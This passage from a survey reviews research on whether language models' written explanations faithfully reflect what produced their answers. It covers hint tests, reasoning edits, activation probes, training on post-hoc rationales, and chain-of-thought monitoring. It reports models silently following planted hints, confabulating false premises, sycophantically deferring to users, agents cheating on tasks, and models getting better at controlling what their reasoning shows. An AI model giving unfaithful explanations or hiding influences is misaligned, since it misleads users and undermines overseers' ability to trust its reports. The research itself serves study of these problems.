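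When GPT was told that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account, the defendant's character still made no significant difference. The effect of precedent disappeared, yet GPT continued to cite precedent in 89% of its explanations.

When Posner and Saran asked GPT to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar, sympathy affected the verdicts, but the explanations never mentioned it. They say that this made GPT more like the human judges. However, GPT agreed more often with the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, which is the opposite of the effect in the human judges.

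The third case is the most like premise repair. Posner and Saran first asked GPT to predict how five fictional judges with different legal philosophies would decide the case in which it had always upheld the conviction. It predicted that two would uphold it, two would overturn it and one would not decide. They then told GPT to decide the case itself using each philosophy in turn, and it upheld the conviction every time, changing its justification to suit the instructions. Under "legal realism", which lets judges consider the practical and moral effects of a ruling, it wrote about the realities of modern warfare and the need to hold enablers accountable. A legal realist could honestly reach that verdict, but the philosophy named in the explanation evidently didn't decide it.

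Posner and Saran repeated the main experiment with several newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro. Most still decided more like the students than the judges. Sympathy affected some of the models that could read the full documents, though not always in the same direction.

### Cushman's defence of rationalization

Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, argues that rationalization has a use. Habit, instinct and social norms also guide people's actions, alongside reasoning, and can carry information that a person has never put into words. When people invent beliefs and desires that would have made an action sensible, and then adopt them, they turn some of that information into explicit beliefs they can reason with. Cushman calls the result a useful fiction because it misdescribes how the action came about but can improve later decisions.

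Suppose Tom has always taken the long way round a field because his parents did. When asked why, he says the ground there must be boggy. This isn't why he avoids the field, since he had never thought about the ground before. His new belief is still true, and lets him warn visitors, if his family began avoiding the field after someone sank to the knees there, but it is false if they began because of a ghost story.

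Thomas and Sarnecka object that rationalization sometimes helps people decide well by making their beliefs less accurate. A belief could be useful without being true, so the usefulness of rationalizing doesn't show that it extracts knowledge. Stafford argues in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated* that the evidence for rationalization is itself overstated. Cushman's account can be tested, because it predicts that stopping people from rationalizing should make their later plans worse.

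Cushman's argument gives some support to premise repair as a way of finding premises. A model's verdicts may reflect patterns in its training data that nobody has stated, and searching for a rule that would justify those verdicts could uncover a good one. Someone would still have to check the rule, as in Tom's case. Cushman also concedes that the story a person tells about the action is fiction even when the beliefs in it are true, which is the point that matters most for faithfulness.

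### From people to language models

These experiments show that people can give a fluent, confident and relevant reason for a verdict even when that reason played no part in producing it. It is therefore unwise to treat fluency, confidence or relevance as evidence that an explanation is faithful, whether a person or a model wrote it. This conclusion doesn't assume that people and models work alike.

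The experiments don't show how often models give false reasons. The 26% and 69% figures depend on human memory and attention, and on a card trick or a hidden slip of paper. Models can behave differently from people when someone alters their answers. Gemma, for example, abandoned most of the wrong answers that researchers planted on an easy task.

The causes of false reasons may also differ between people and language models. A language model has no separate left hemisphere, and it presumably doesn't fear embarrassment as a shopper might. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT's training texts may have taught it the official account of how judges decide. If so, a model trained on judges' opinions could learn to leave sympathy out of its explanations whether or not sympathy affects its verdicts.

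People's preferences also tend to shift to match their rationalizations, which may not happen with a model. Taya and colleagues note that participants in choice-blindness experiments often come to like the option they mistakenly defended. Their stated reasons can then better predict what they choose next. Writing an explanation doesn't change a language model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine how it responds. The explanation can influence the rest of that conversation, but the model won't have it when another user asks about Ana in a new one.

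Each judge saw only one defendant, so Spamann and Klöhn could show that sympathy swayed the group but not which judges it swayed. Models are easier to test in this respect, because a researcher can give the same model both versions of a case as many times as necessary, with nothing carried over between runs.

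## Testing whether a model's stated reasons produced its answer

Suppose a researcher gives a model the beach version of Ana's story twice, once with the user's remark "I think she behaved badly" and once without it. If the verdict changes, the remark probably caused the change, and the researcher can check whether the explanation mentions it. Researchers have run many hint tests like this one. They also edit a model's written reasoning to see whether the answer changes, and they look for the answer in the model's internal activations before it has written anything.

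### Hint tests

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues used a hidden pattern as the hint. Barez and colleagues describe a multiple-choice prompt in which the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations gave reasons for the chosen option and never mentioned the pattern.

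Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions and gave them to two reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

Barez and colleagues describe another case that closely resembles premise repair. Researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. Its derivation gave a cosine as 0.8, equated that to 4/5, and concluded that the answer was 4. An analysis of the model's internal computation showed that it had worked backwards, choosing 0.8 because that value would lead to 4.

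*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints that all pointed to the same wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a hint worded as text made the model switch to that answer. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

| Hint | What the model reads | Acknowledged |
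|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Metadata | A tag marks this option as the answer key | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Unethical | Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The sixth hint, which moved the wrong answer to first place, changed too few answers to be useful. Overall, the models acknowledged 69.7% of the hints they followed, with rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used explained very little of the difference between models.

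The consistency hint is the most relevant to premise repair, because a model defending its own verdict also has an earlier answer in its context. Models acknowledged this hint the least.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here and 39% in Chen and colleagues' test, but the difference is not good evidence of progress. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader standard, and the model may have changed in the meantime. A second way of classifying the same 10,276 cases raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%.

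A model may also report some hints more readily than others. Young cites a test on 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that holds more widely, tests that use only misleading hints could overstate how often models acknowledge hints that give the right answer.

### What counts as acknowledging a hint

Users often see only a model's final answer, not the thinking before it. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), the same 12 models followed a hint in 10,506 cases. Words related to the hint appeared in both the thinking and the answer in 32.4% of cases, only in the thinking in 55.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. GPT-OSS-120B followed hints 819 times without using any of these words in an answer.

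Searching for keywords is a crude method. The keywords for the consistency hint include "consistent", which a model could write for other reasons, and longer thinking gives more chances for an accidental match. By this count, 72.2% of consistency cases mentioned the hint only in the thinking, although Claude Sonnet 4 had found an acknowledgement in only 35.5%. Still, a reader who sees only the final text clearly misses a lot, and the explanation a user gets from a repair loop is also a final text.

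A model can also mention a hint without admitting that it acted on it. It might write that the user disapproves of Ana, then discuss promises and condemn her. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies ...*, therefore checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. They gave 15 open-weight models information about the user's views along with questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The information was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the views. It came either in the user's message or from a tool the model had apparently called.

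All 15 models recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the user's views or when the information came from a tool. The difference between information in the user's message and information from a tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close the gap. Each question had only two sides, so some answers must have matched the user's views by chance, and not every unrecorded match is a concealed influence. But chance can't easily explain why the same text had different effects depending on where it appeared. An opinion about Ana that a model found in an old email might be harder to detect than one in the user's question.

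Barez and colleagues point out that hint tests can show that a model's explanations leave out causes, as when it rarely acknowledges hints that changed its answers. But even if the model always acknowledges those hints, the tests can't show that the rest of its stated reasoning contributed to the answers.

### When nobody plants a hint

Models also defend contradictory answers when nobody has tried to influence them. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) cites work by Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) that found superficially coherent arguments for such answers in more natural settings. For example, a model might condemn Ana in one conversation and clear her in the next, with a good argument each time. That alone wouldn't prove that either argument was a rationalization, because an undecided model might really have reasoned differently each time. There would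 be more reason to suspect rationalization if the model's verdicts followed a pattern that it never mentioned in its arguments.

Models' moral verdicts change in response to things that an explanation would be unlikely to mention. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Changing a trivial detail, or adding or removing a sentence, altered 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the 4–13% of verdicts that changed when the models were simply asked again. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3%.

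The format of the request mattered even more. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied where the instructions appeared and whether the model gave its verdict or its explanation first. Verdicts under the structured formats agreed only 67.6% of the time. A model's explanation of why Ana did wrong would presumably mention promises and excuses, even if a different format would have changed the verdict.

Their results also show that a model can move away from the user's opinion, rather than adopt it as in the beach example. When narrators added that they didn't think they had done anything wrong, this often made the models more critical. Someone testing for the influence of a user's opinion should therefore look for changes in both directions.

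More recent models show a similar mismatch between reasons and causes. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, o3, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 by editing the scenarios in which they made decisions. The models' stated rationales omitted some factors that changed the decisions and stressed others that had little effect. The rationales still had some predictive value. When a model justified its choice by expected value, changing the scenario accordingly moved its decision in the predicted direction 59% to 88% of the time, depending on the model.

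### Editing the reasoning

Hint tests can show that an explanation left something out. Researchers test whether the stated reasons affected the answer by changing those reasons. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model's explanation of why the square root of 144 is 12 includes the step 144 = 12 × 12. Deleting the step doesn't change the answer, so the model evidently didn't need to write it.

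Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, turned this idea into a large test with 7,186 problems in areas including mathematics, code and law. They first record a model's normal output. Then they insert a subtly flawed argument for another answer at the start of the model's thinking, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. They count the model as faithful on a problem if it meets two conditions:

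- **Consistent stance.** The reasoning, any explanation and the final answer all support the same position, or the text says what was wrong with the earlier position before abandoning it. This has to hold both with and without the inserted argument.
- **Causal influence.** The inserted argument changes the position taken in the model's subsequent reasoning or in its final answer.

Suppose a model normally reasons that Ana did wrong and answers accordingly. The researchers insert an argument that her brother's illness excused her. The definitions give these results:

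| What the model does next | Consistent stance | Causal influence | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues that she was excused and clears her | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Argues that she was excused but condemns her without comment | No | Yes | No |
| Ignores the argument and condemns her as before | No | No | No |
| Says what is wrong with the argument and condemns her as before | Yes | No | No |

The last row seems harsh, because a model that openly rejects a bad argument is behaving well, and its final answer may depend entirely on the reasons it gives. A low score therefore doesn't always mean a model is rationalizing.

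Across 12 open models, 49.7% of the outputs failed. The share that passed ranged from 26% for Magistral-Small to 73% for Qwen3-32B. Most failures were inconsistencies after the insertion, so the strict treatment of open rejection can't explain most of them. A typical problem was the silent correction, in which a model drops the inserted argument without saying why. Models failed most often in code and mathematics, where 24% and 28% of outputs passed, compared with 70% for legal questions. Han and colleagues suggest that a model has to abandon an error in mathematics to reach the right answer, while in law it can defend several positions. They also found that accuracy was a poor guide to faithfulness once they controlled for the model and the task.

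The result of such a test can depend on whether researchers remove the reasoning or replace it. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did both with five small models. In one task, the models had to spot anachronisms in statements about history. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of their answers, so the models mostly didn't need it. Replacing it with an argument for the wrong answer changed more than half of every model's answers, so the models could still follow an argument they were given.

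Edited reasoning may also be unlike anything the model would write. Barez and colleagues note that the answer might then change because the text is strange rather than because the deleted step mattered.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, avoided this difficulty by leaving the text alone and intervening inside the model:

1. The model answers a question directly, and again after writing a chain of thought. The researchers keep the cases in which both answers are the same.
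2. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many simpler features, lists the features active at the point where the model gives each answer. The researchers treat these features as concepts.
3. They remove the concepts shared by both runs from the direct run and measure how far the probability of the answer falls.

In five models with up to 9 billion parameters, removing the shared concepts lowered the probability much more than removing the same number of other concepts, which had almost no effect. But cases with above-average overlap were only slightly more likely to have an above-average fall in probability (54%, compared with 50% for all cases). In a case study, some concepts that affected the answer never appeared in the written reasoning.

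Wang and colleagues interpret a large fall as evidence of faithfulness, but rationalization could produce one too. The features active when a model answers presumably include some that represent the answer itself. If the model had already settled on B and then wrote an argument for it, those features would be active in both runs, and removing them would make B less likely.

### Looking for the answer before the model writes

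If a model has settled on its answer before it starts to reason, its activations may already contain signs of that answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin looked for such signs in Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint and labelled each response by comparing the two answers:

- **Motivated:** the model switches to the hinted answer.
- **Resistant:** the model keeps its original answer, which differs from the hint.
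- **Aligned:** the model gives the hinted answer both times.

If the hint is that Ana did wrong, a model is motivated if it clears her without the hint but condemns her with it, and aligned if it condemns her both times. Both models might write the same explanation when given the hint, so a reader couldn't tell from the text which one was motivated.

One of the three hints attributed the answer to an expert, and another put it in a tag. The third, the consistency hint, inserted it as the model's own previous response, then asked the model to explain its reasoning and give a final answer. This closely matches a repair loop with a fixed verdict, except that the model could still change its answer. The consistency hint produced the largest share of motivated responses. Motivated responses were also much more common on common-sense questions than on algebra problems, where the models often ignored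 the hint. Moral questions like Ana's seem closer to common-sense questions, though the experiment didn't include any.

Mirtaheri and Belkin then trained probes, which are small programs that predict a label from a model's activations. They used only responses whose reasoning didn't openly mention the hint. A probe applied after the reasoning was better at distinguishing motivated from aligned responses than GPT-5-nano, which read the whole text. A probe applied before the model had written anything did about as well as GPT-5-nano.

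They also tested whether the early probe could distinguish motivated responses from all others. Its chance of ranking a motivated response above another kind ranged from 65% to 82%, compared with 50% for guessing. This is well above chance but too unreliable to decide an individual case, and the results come from small models and artificial hints.

In one experiment with Qwen, Mirtaheri and Belkin tracked how accurately a probe predicted which answer the hint had suggested. Its accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing, and rose to 95% near the end. They think the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer, even when the text never mentions the hint.

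Cox and colleagues found early answers without planting a hint. They used probes to predict a model's final yes or no from its activations just before it began to reason. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B. The last column uses the same kind of score as before, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
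| Is there an anachronism? | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Is this behaviour acceptable? | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Is this sports claim plausible? | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Does this conclusion follow? | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe was least accurate on the tasks where writing out the reasoning helped the model most. On the logic task, the model apparently worked out many of its answers as it wrote. On the question most like Ana's, about acceptable behaviour, reasoning didn't improve the model's accuracy, and the probe could predict the answer almost perfectly.

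To test whether these early signals affect the answer, Cox and colleagues strengthened or reversed them while the model was writing. This changed answers much more often than an equally strong push in an unrelated direction, at least in the larger models. In a reasoning model, neither kind of push changed many answers, so the finding may not apply to reasoning models.

When the push led to a wrong answer, the explanations often failed in one of two ways. Some included a made-up false premise that supported the answer. For example, a model that had been right about a sports claim changed its answer and wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, using the word more narrowly than psychologists do. Other explanations had true premises but a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

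A verifier would accept the false premise about Messi if the conclusion followed from it. It would reject the second kind of explanation, and a repair loop would then prompt the model for more premises. Since true premises can't entail a wrong answer, any successful repair would have to add a false premise, and the result would be a confabulation that no longer has a visible gap.

However, a model that reaches its answer early may still explain it faithfully rather than rationalize it. For example, it might immediately judge that Ana acted wrongly because she broke a promise for no good reason, then write down that reason. A probe that finds the verdict early doesn't show what produced it.

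### Why unfaithful reasoning can still be informative

Some researchers think these results understate how useful chains of thought are. Sydney Von Arx and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, argued in 2025 that a model's thinking can be informative even when it is unfaithful. Young agrees, because the thinking contained words related to the hint in about 88% of cases. One incriminating sentence may be enough for someone looking for signs of a bad influence, even if the model's account of its reasoning is incomplete.

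Barez and colleagues cite work by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which chains of thought revealed that AI agents were cheating on their tasks. OpenAI has said that monitoring chains of thought would probably have caught its agents' unauthorised activity in a 2026 incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, if the monitoring had been running.

A related argument is that some problems are too hard for a model to solve without writing down intermediate steps, so the written steps are part of the computation and would be difficult to leave out. The results on the logic task fit this argument, but it offers little reassurance about a verdict like the one on Ana, which a model can reach without writing anything.

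A model may also need to write before it answers even if it doesn't use what the words mean. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which models solved more problems after producing meaningless filler such as dots. The extra text let the models do more computation, but nobody could have learned anything from reading it.

Mayne and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure something closer to what an overseer needs, which is whether an explanation helps to predict a model's other answers. A second model sees a question, the first model's answer and a similar question, and predicts how the first model will answer the similar one. It does this with and without the first model's explanation. The difference in accuracy is the simulatability gain:

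gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

For example, the second question might describe a patient who is identical except for a higher genetic risk of diabetes. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), which reuses the test, lists seven sets of questions. Six ask for predictions about people, and the seventh asks which group an autonomous vehicle should spare. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models' explanations help predict their behaviour.

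This is good evidence that the explanations contain information about the models. It doesn't show that they are complete, because an explanation can improve predictions on average while omitting an important cause. The choice of questions also matters. The explanation in the beach case would mislead a predictor if the second question removed the user's remark or Ana's promise, but the test might never reveal this problem if every question varied only irrelevant details.

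### Frontier models in late 2026

Most of these experiments used small or open-weight models, partly because developers restrict access to the most advanced ones. Han and colleagues note that closed models often have safeguards against editing their reasoning. When they supplied the edited reasoning in conversation instead, the models tended to treat it as something the user had said.

Outsiders therefore rely largely on what developers publish. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviewed disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind up to mid-October 2026 and found that none of these developers reported a full set of faithfulness tests. The paper recommends hint tests to detect rationalization, editing the reasoning to check whether the model depends on what it says, and paraphrasing the reasoning to find information hidden in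 the exact wording. If performance drops after paraphrasing, that suggests the original words carried information a reader couldn't see.

The available reports are not encouraging. OpenAI said the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was substantially harder to monitor than that of its previous models, and less faithful in some scenarios. It also said the model could do many more tasks without a chain of thought. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier models, but that its reasoning was still legible and informative. Anthropic's tests still found unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in more powerful models.

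OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra was much better than its predecessors at controlling what appears in its chain of thought. Davies and Bearman point out that being able to hide reasoning doesn't mean a model will do so. But the argument that models need to write down their reasoning applies only to tasks they can't do otherwise, so it covers fewer tasks as models get better at working without written reasoning.

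### Testing a repair loop

As discussed earlier, the evaluations of VeriCoT, Logic-Explainer, and Explanation-Refiner and its successors measured completed proofs, premise quality and answer accuracy, but not whether an added premise had influenced the model's verdict. NSF-CoT comes closer to measuring this, but it can't trace common-sense premises.

A hint test would be the easiest to run. A researcher could ask the model for its own verdict in a separate conversation before giving it the fixed one. If the model clears Ana there, a repaired explanation of why she did wrong can't give the model's reasons for its own verdict. If the model also condemns her, the premises in the explanation may or may not be the ones it used. In Mirtaheri and Belkin's terms, the first case is motivated and the second is aligned. No case can be resistant, because the loop doesn't allow the model to reject the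 fixed verdict.

When the model supplies the verdict itself, the researcher could run the whole loop with and without the user's opinion. The researcher should save the explanations from both before and after the repair, in case the loop deletes an honest mention of that opinion.

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) describes an edit test that would also suit this purpose. A model rewrites its explanation, with as few changes as possible, so that it supports a different answer. In a new session, the model answers the original question given the rewritten explanation. If the answer changes as intended, the original explanation counts as faithful. For Ana, the model might change "Breaking a promise is wrong unless it was impossible to keep" to "Breaking a promise is wrong unless a relative was ill".

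Passing this test would be only weak evidence that the stated reasons produced the answer. Cox and colleagues' models often followed a replacement argument even when they hadn't needed an argument to reach their original answers. A model might clear Ana because it had just read a premise that excused her, even if the original premise hadn't led it to condemn her.

Simulatability gain would be more revealing. A second model could predict the original model's verdicts on other broken promises, using the explanation first without the added premises and then with them. If the repair added a rule that the model really applies, the predictions should improve. If the added rule only completes the proof, the predictions might stay the same or get worse.

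With an open-weight model, a researcher could also look for features that represent promises and suppress them while the model judges Ana. If the model still condemns her just as readily, the promise probably had little to do with the verdict. This test would be harder to interpret than the others, because a model may have several routes to the same answer and could use another when one is blocked.

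## Training models on explanations written after the answer

Developers can also train models on repaired explanations. Each justification written for a known answer then becomes an example of how to reason. The trained model may learn to reach its verdicts through that kind of reasoning, or it may learn only to write similar text around verdicts it reaches in some other way.

### STaR and the deleted hint

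Researchers were training models on justifications for known answers well before premise repair. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had a model produce most of its own training data, starting from a large set of questions with answers and about ten worked explanations. Each round goes as follows:

1. The model writes an explanation, called a rationale, and then an answer to each question.
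2. The system keeps the rationales that ended in the right answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the system marks the right answer and asks for another rationale. It keeps the new one if it ends in the marked answer. Zelikman and colleagues call this step "rationalization".
4. The system deletes the mark from the question, "as if the model had come up with the rationale without the hint".
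5. The researchers train a fresh copy of the original model on both sets of rationales, and this copy starts the next round.

In step 1, the model draws a rationale r from p(r | x), where x is the question. In step 3, it draws one from p(r | x, y), where y is the right answer. Training then teaches the model to write, from x alone, rationales that it could find only when given y.

The model was GPT-J, which is tiny by current standards. The table gives its percentage accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday life (CommonsenseQA) and on school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

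| Training | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5 | 10.7 |

Most of the improvement came from rationales the model had found without a hint. On CommonsenseQA, rationalization added another 3.7 points. It also seems to have helped the model solve more training questions without a hint, since the final model solved 78% of them this way, compared with 70% without rationalization. On GSM8K, the version with rationalization scored 0.6 points higher, a difference of about eight test questions, but it also had ten more rounds of training.

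So training on rationalizations can improve a model's answers. Its effect on the model's reasons is less clear, because STaR's filter checks only the final answer, and a random guess among five options passes a fifth of the time. For example, when asked where a small dog is likely to be barking after a squirrel runs up to its home, the model wrote "Squirrels are not small dogs" and concluded that the answer was a tree. The rationale passed even though its only factual statement has nothing to do with trees.

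In a variant where some training examples still contained hints, the model learned to rely on them. When asked where Billy might have waited for his wife to arrive from France, it wrote that people can wait for flights at an airport, but then chose the expected answer, the train station. Zelikman and colleagues warn that yes-or-no questions produce many poor rationales because guesses are so often right. Whether Ana did wrong is a yes-or-no question.

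V-STaR, a later method described in *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), also uses the wrong solutions that STaR throws away to train a second model to tell good solutions from bad ones. *EpiCaR* (2026) treats STaR as an "accuracy-first" method that often harms calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A model trained only on successful arguments has seen few arguments that should have left it unsure.

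### Rationales that fit the verdict but may not affect it

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, tested more directly what a model learns from rationales written for a known verdict. The task was to judge whether an image would persuade people of a message, such as "Make coffee at home". A larger teacher model received the image, the message and human raters' verdict, and wrote rationales for that verdict. Four smaller student models then learned to write a rationale followed by a verdict.

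Students trained this way were about as accurate as students trained on the verdicts alone, with differences ranging from 0.4 points worse to 3.6 points better. But their rationales looked much better than before training. A judge model found 79% of them supported by the image on average, up from 62%, and the share that fitted the student's own verdict rose by about nine points.

Lee and colleagues also checked whether the verdict depended on the evidence in the rationale. They had an image editor weaken that evidence, for example by making a coffee machine less prominent, and measured whether the student became less confident in its original verdict. On average, its confidence fell less often after training than before. The change was largest for one student, LLaVA, and human checkers judged only about 75% of the edits successful, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, training made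 the rationales fit the verdicts better without making the verdicts more sensitive to the cited evidence.

### Training on chains that pass a verifier

A verifier could remove rationales like the one about squirrels, since nothing in it entails that the answer is a tree. Feng and colleagues used VeriCoT as such a filter. They collected chains of thought from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, either on randomly chosen chains or on chains that passed both the solver and the judge.

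They then trained the second version further on preference pairs. Each pair contained one passing and one failing chain for the same question, and the training made the passing chain more likely relative to the failing one. All figures below are percentages.

| Training | BioASQ: chains that pass | BioASQ: right answers | ProofWriter: chains that pass | ProofWriter: right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
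| None | 22.8 | 77.4 | 21.8 | 47.5 |
| Random chains | 22.9 | 78.5 | 24.6 | 47.3 |
| Verified chains | 22.9 | 79.7 | 23.2 | 51.1 |
| Verified chains, then preference pairs | 26.8 | 79.4 | 27.8 | 51.8 |

Training on verified chains instead of random ones improved accuracy but not validity. The pass rate was the same on BioASQ and slightly lower on ProofWriter. Feng and colleagues attribute the accuracy gain to verified chains containing more right answers. If so, the student may have benefited more from better answers than from better reasoning. Training another copy on chains selected with an answer key, without a verifier, would help to separate these effects, though VeriCoT's signal is most useful in practice where no answer key exists.

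Preference pairs had nearly the opposite effect. They raised the pass rate by four or five points and left accuracy almost unchanged. The published figures imply that on ProofWriter, the share of answers that passed rose from 37% to 44% for right answers and from 9% to 10% for wrong ones. On BioASQ, it rose from 25% to 28% for right answers and from 16% to 21% for wrong ones. Few wrong answers passed in either case, so the BioASQ result only hints that the model had learned to write chains that pass whether or not they are right.

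Preference training could also reinforce a verifier's mistakes. For instance, a preference pair made from the two chains in the tax example would teach a model to drop a caution and keep an overbroad rule.

### Information in the rationale that its words don't express

Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, tried to tie a model's rationale to a verifier's result by training its internal activations. Their models learn from sequences that contain a problem, a rationale and a claim that a program can check, such as whether the proof assistant Lean accepts a certain proof. During training, a small classifier tries to predict the program's label from the average of the model's activations over the rationale. The training minimises a combined error:

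L = L_LM + λ_claim L_claim + λ_cons L_cons

L_LM measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, L_claim measures errors in the claim, and L_cons measures the classifier's errors. Each λ sets how much its term counts.

A classifier that succeeds shows only that the label is readable from the activations. Ananthula and Kumarappan therefore apply a series of stronger tests:

| Test | What success shows |
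|---|---|
| The classifier predicts the program's label. | The rationale's activations contain the information. |
| Researchers swap in a rationale with the opposite label, and the prediction changes with it. | The classifier gets the information from the rationale. |
| Researchers replace the rationale's activations with those from another example, and the model's claim changes. | The model uses the information. |
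| The written rationale matches the problem. | The words express the information. |

On the Lean problems, the training raised the classifier's accuracy from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 100%. The classifier also passed the second test, predicting failure when researchers paired a correct proof with a rationale for why a proof would fail. In a simpler artificial task, replacing activations early in the model changed the claim in 73% to 89% of cases, compared with 31% for a model without the extra training.

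In the last test, a model correctly labelled the running time of a program that sorts a list by repeatedly finding the smallest remaining item. The label was O(n²), meaning that the time grows with the square of the list's length. But the model's prose read "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass" and gave the running time as O(n). The classifier's average score across the code problems was 98.6%, but in a controlled rerun, the prose gave the right running time in only about 18% of the cases reviewed.

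Ananthula and Kumarappan deliberately trained the model on explanations that belonged to other programs, so the wrong prose is less surprising than it looks. The experiment does show that training the activations didn't correct the text, even when they multiplied the weight on L_cons by 10,000. They suggest rewarding the text itself when it agrees with the verifier. This could produce accurate descriptions of the code, but they may still not be the model's reasons for its claims.

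### How training can teach a model to skip its steps

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, watched very small models learn to ignore their own written reasoning. The models trained on sums with one intermediate step, such as:

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The numbers wrap around at 97, like hours on a clock, so −1 becomes 96. In some examples, the researchers replaced the 18 with a random number but kept the correct final answer. In others, they corrupted the original sum. A model could therefore predict the final answer by finishing the written step or by working out the original sum directly. To see which it did, the researchers changed the written step and checked whether the answer changed.

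The models followed the written steps when few of them were corrupt. Above a certain level of corruption, the models ignored the steps because the original sum was a better guide to the answer. With corruption in 10% of the steps and 1% of the original sums, a single model changed its method during training. It first followed the written step, then became very uncertain whenever the step conflicted with the original sum, and finally ignored the step. When the original sum was harder, models kept following the steps at higher levels of corruption, because skipping the step was harder to learn.

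The squirrel rationale resembles a corrupted step, since a useless statement comes before the right answer. Many examples like it might teach a larger model that its rationales don't matter. This is an extrapolation from three-layer models, and the experiments didn't include reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily to train reasoning.

Repaired explanations should mostly avoid this problem, because their premises entail the verdict and the model can safely reason from one to the other. But they create a different problem, because a loop can often find good premises for either verdict, as the two explanations of Ana's case showed. A training example shows which premises go with the chosen verdict, but not how to choose premises before knowing the verdict.

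A model trained on such examples might therefore reach the verdict "Ana did wrong" internally, write premises to fit it, and then derive the verdict from those premises. If a researcher edited the premises, the answer would change, so the model would seem to depend on its stated reasons, even though it had chosen the original premises to fit the verdict. None of these studies tested for this pattern, but probes found early signs of an answer in some models, which suggests that it is possible.

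### Rewarding explanations that predict behaviour

Training can also select explanations for how well they predict what the model does. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, start with two versions of a question, for example one with a hint about the answer and one without:

1. The model reasons about both versions and answers them.
2. A second model, the simulator, sees the hinted version with the first model's reasoning and answer. It predicts the first model's answer to the version without the hint.
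3. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful.
4. If it is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the hint's influence openly. It has up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
5. Training makes the faithful reasoning more likely and the unfaithful reasoning less likely.

The reward doesn't depend on whether the model should have followed the hint, so a model may keep deferring to users as long as its reasoning shows that it does.

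One of their examples closely resembles the beach version of Ana's story. A woman has eaten the last doughnut, which her husband was saving for the morning, and asks whether this was really so bad. The user adds, "I think the answer is no". Before training, the model called the act minor and answered no, without giving the user's opinion as a reason. After training, it still answered no, but first explained why people would usually condemn the act and then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." Without the user's remark, the model condemned the act.

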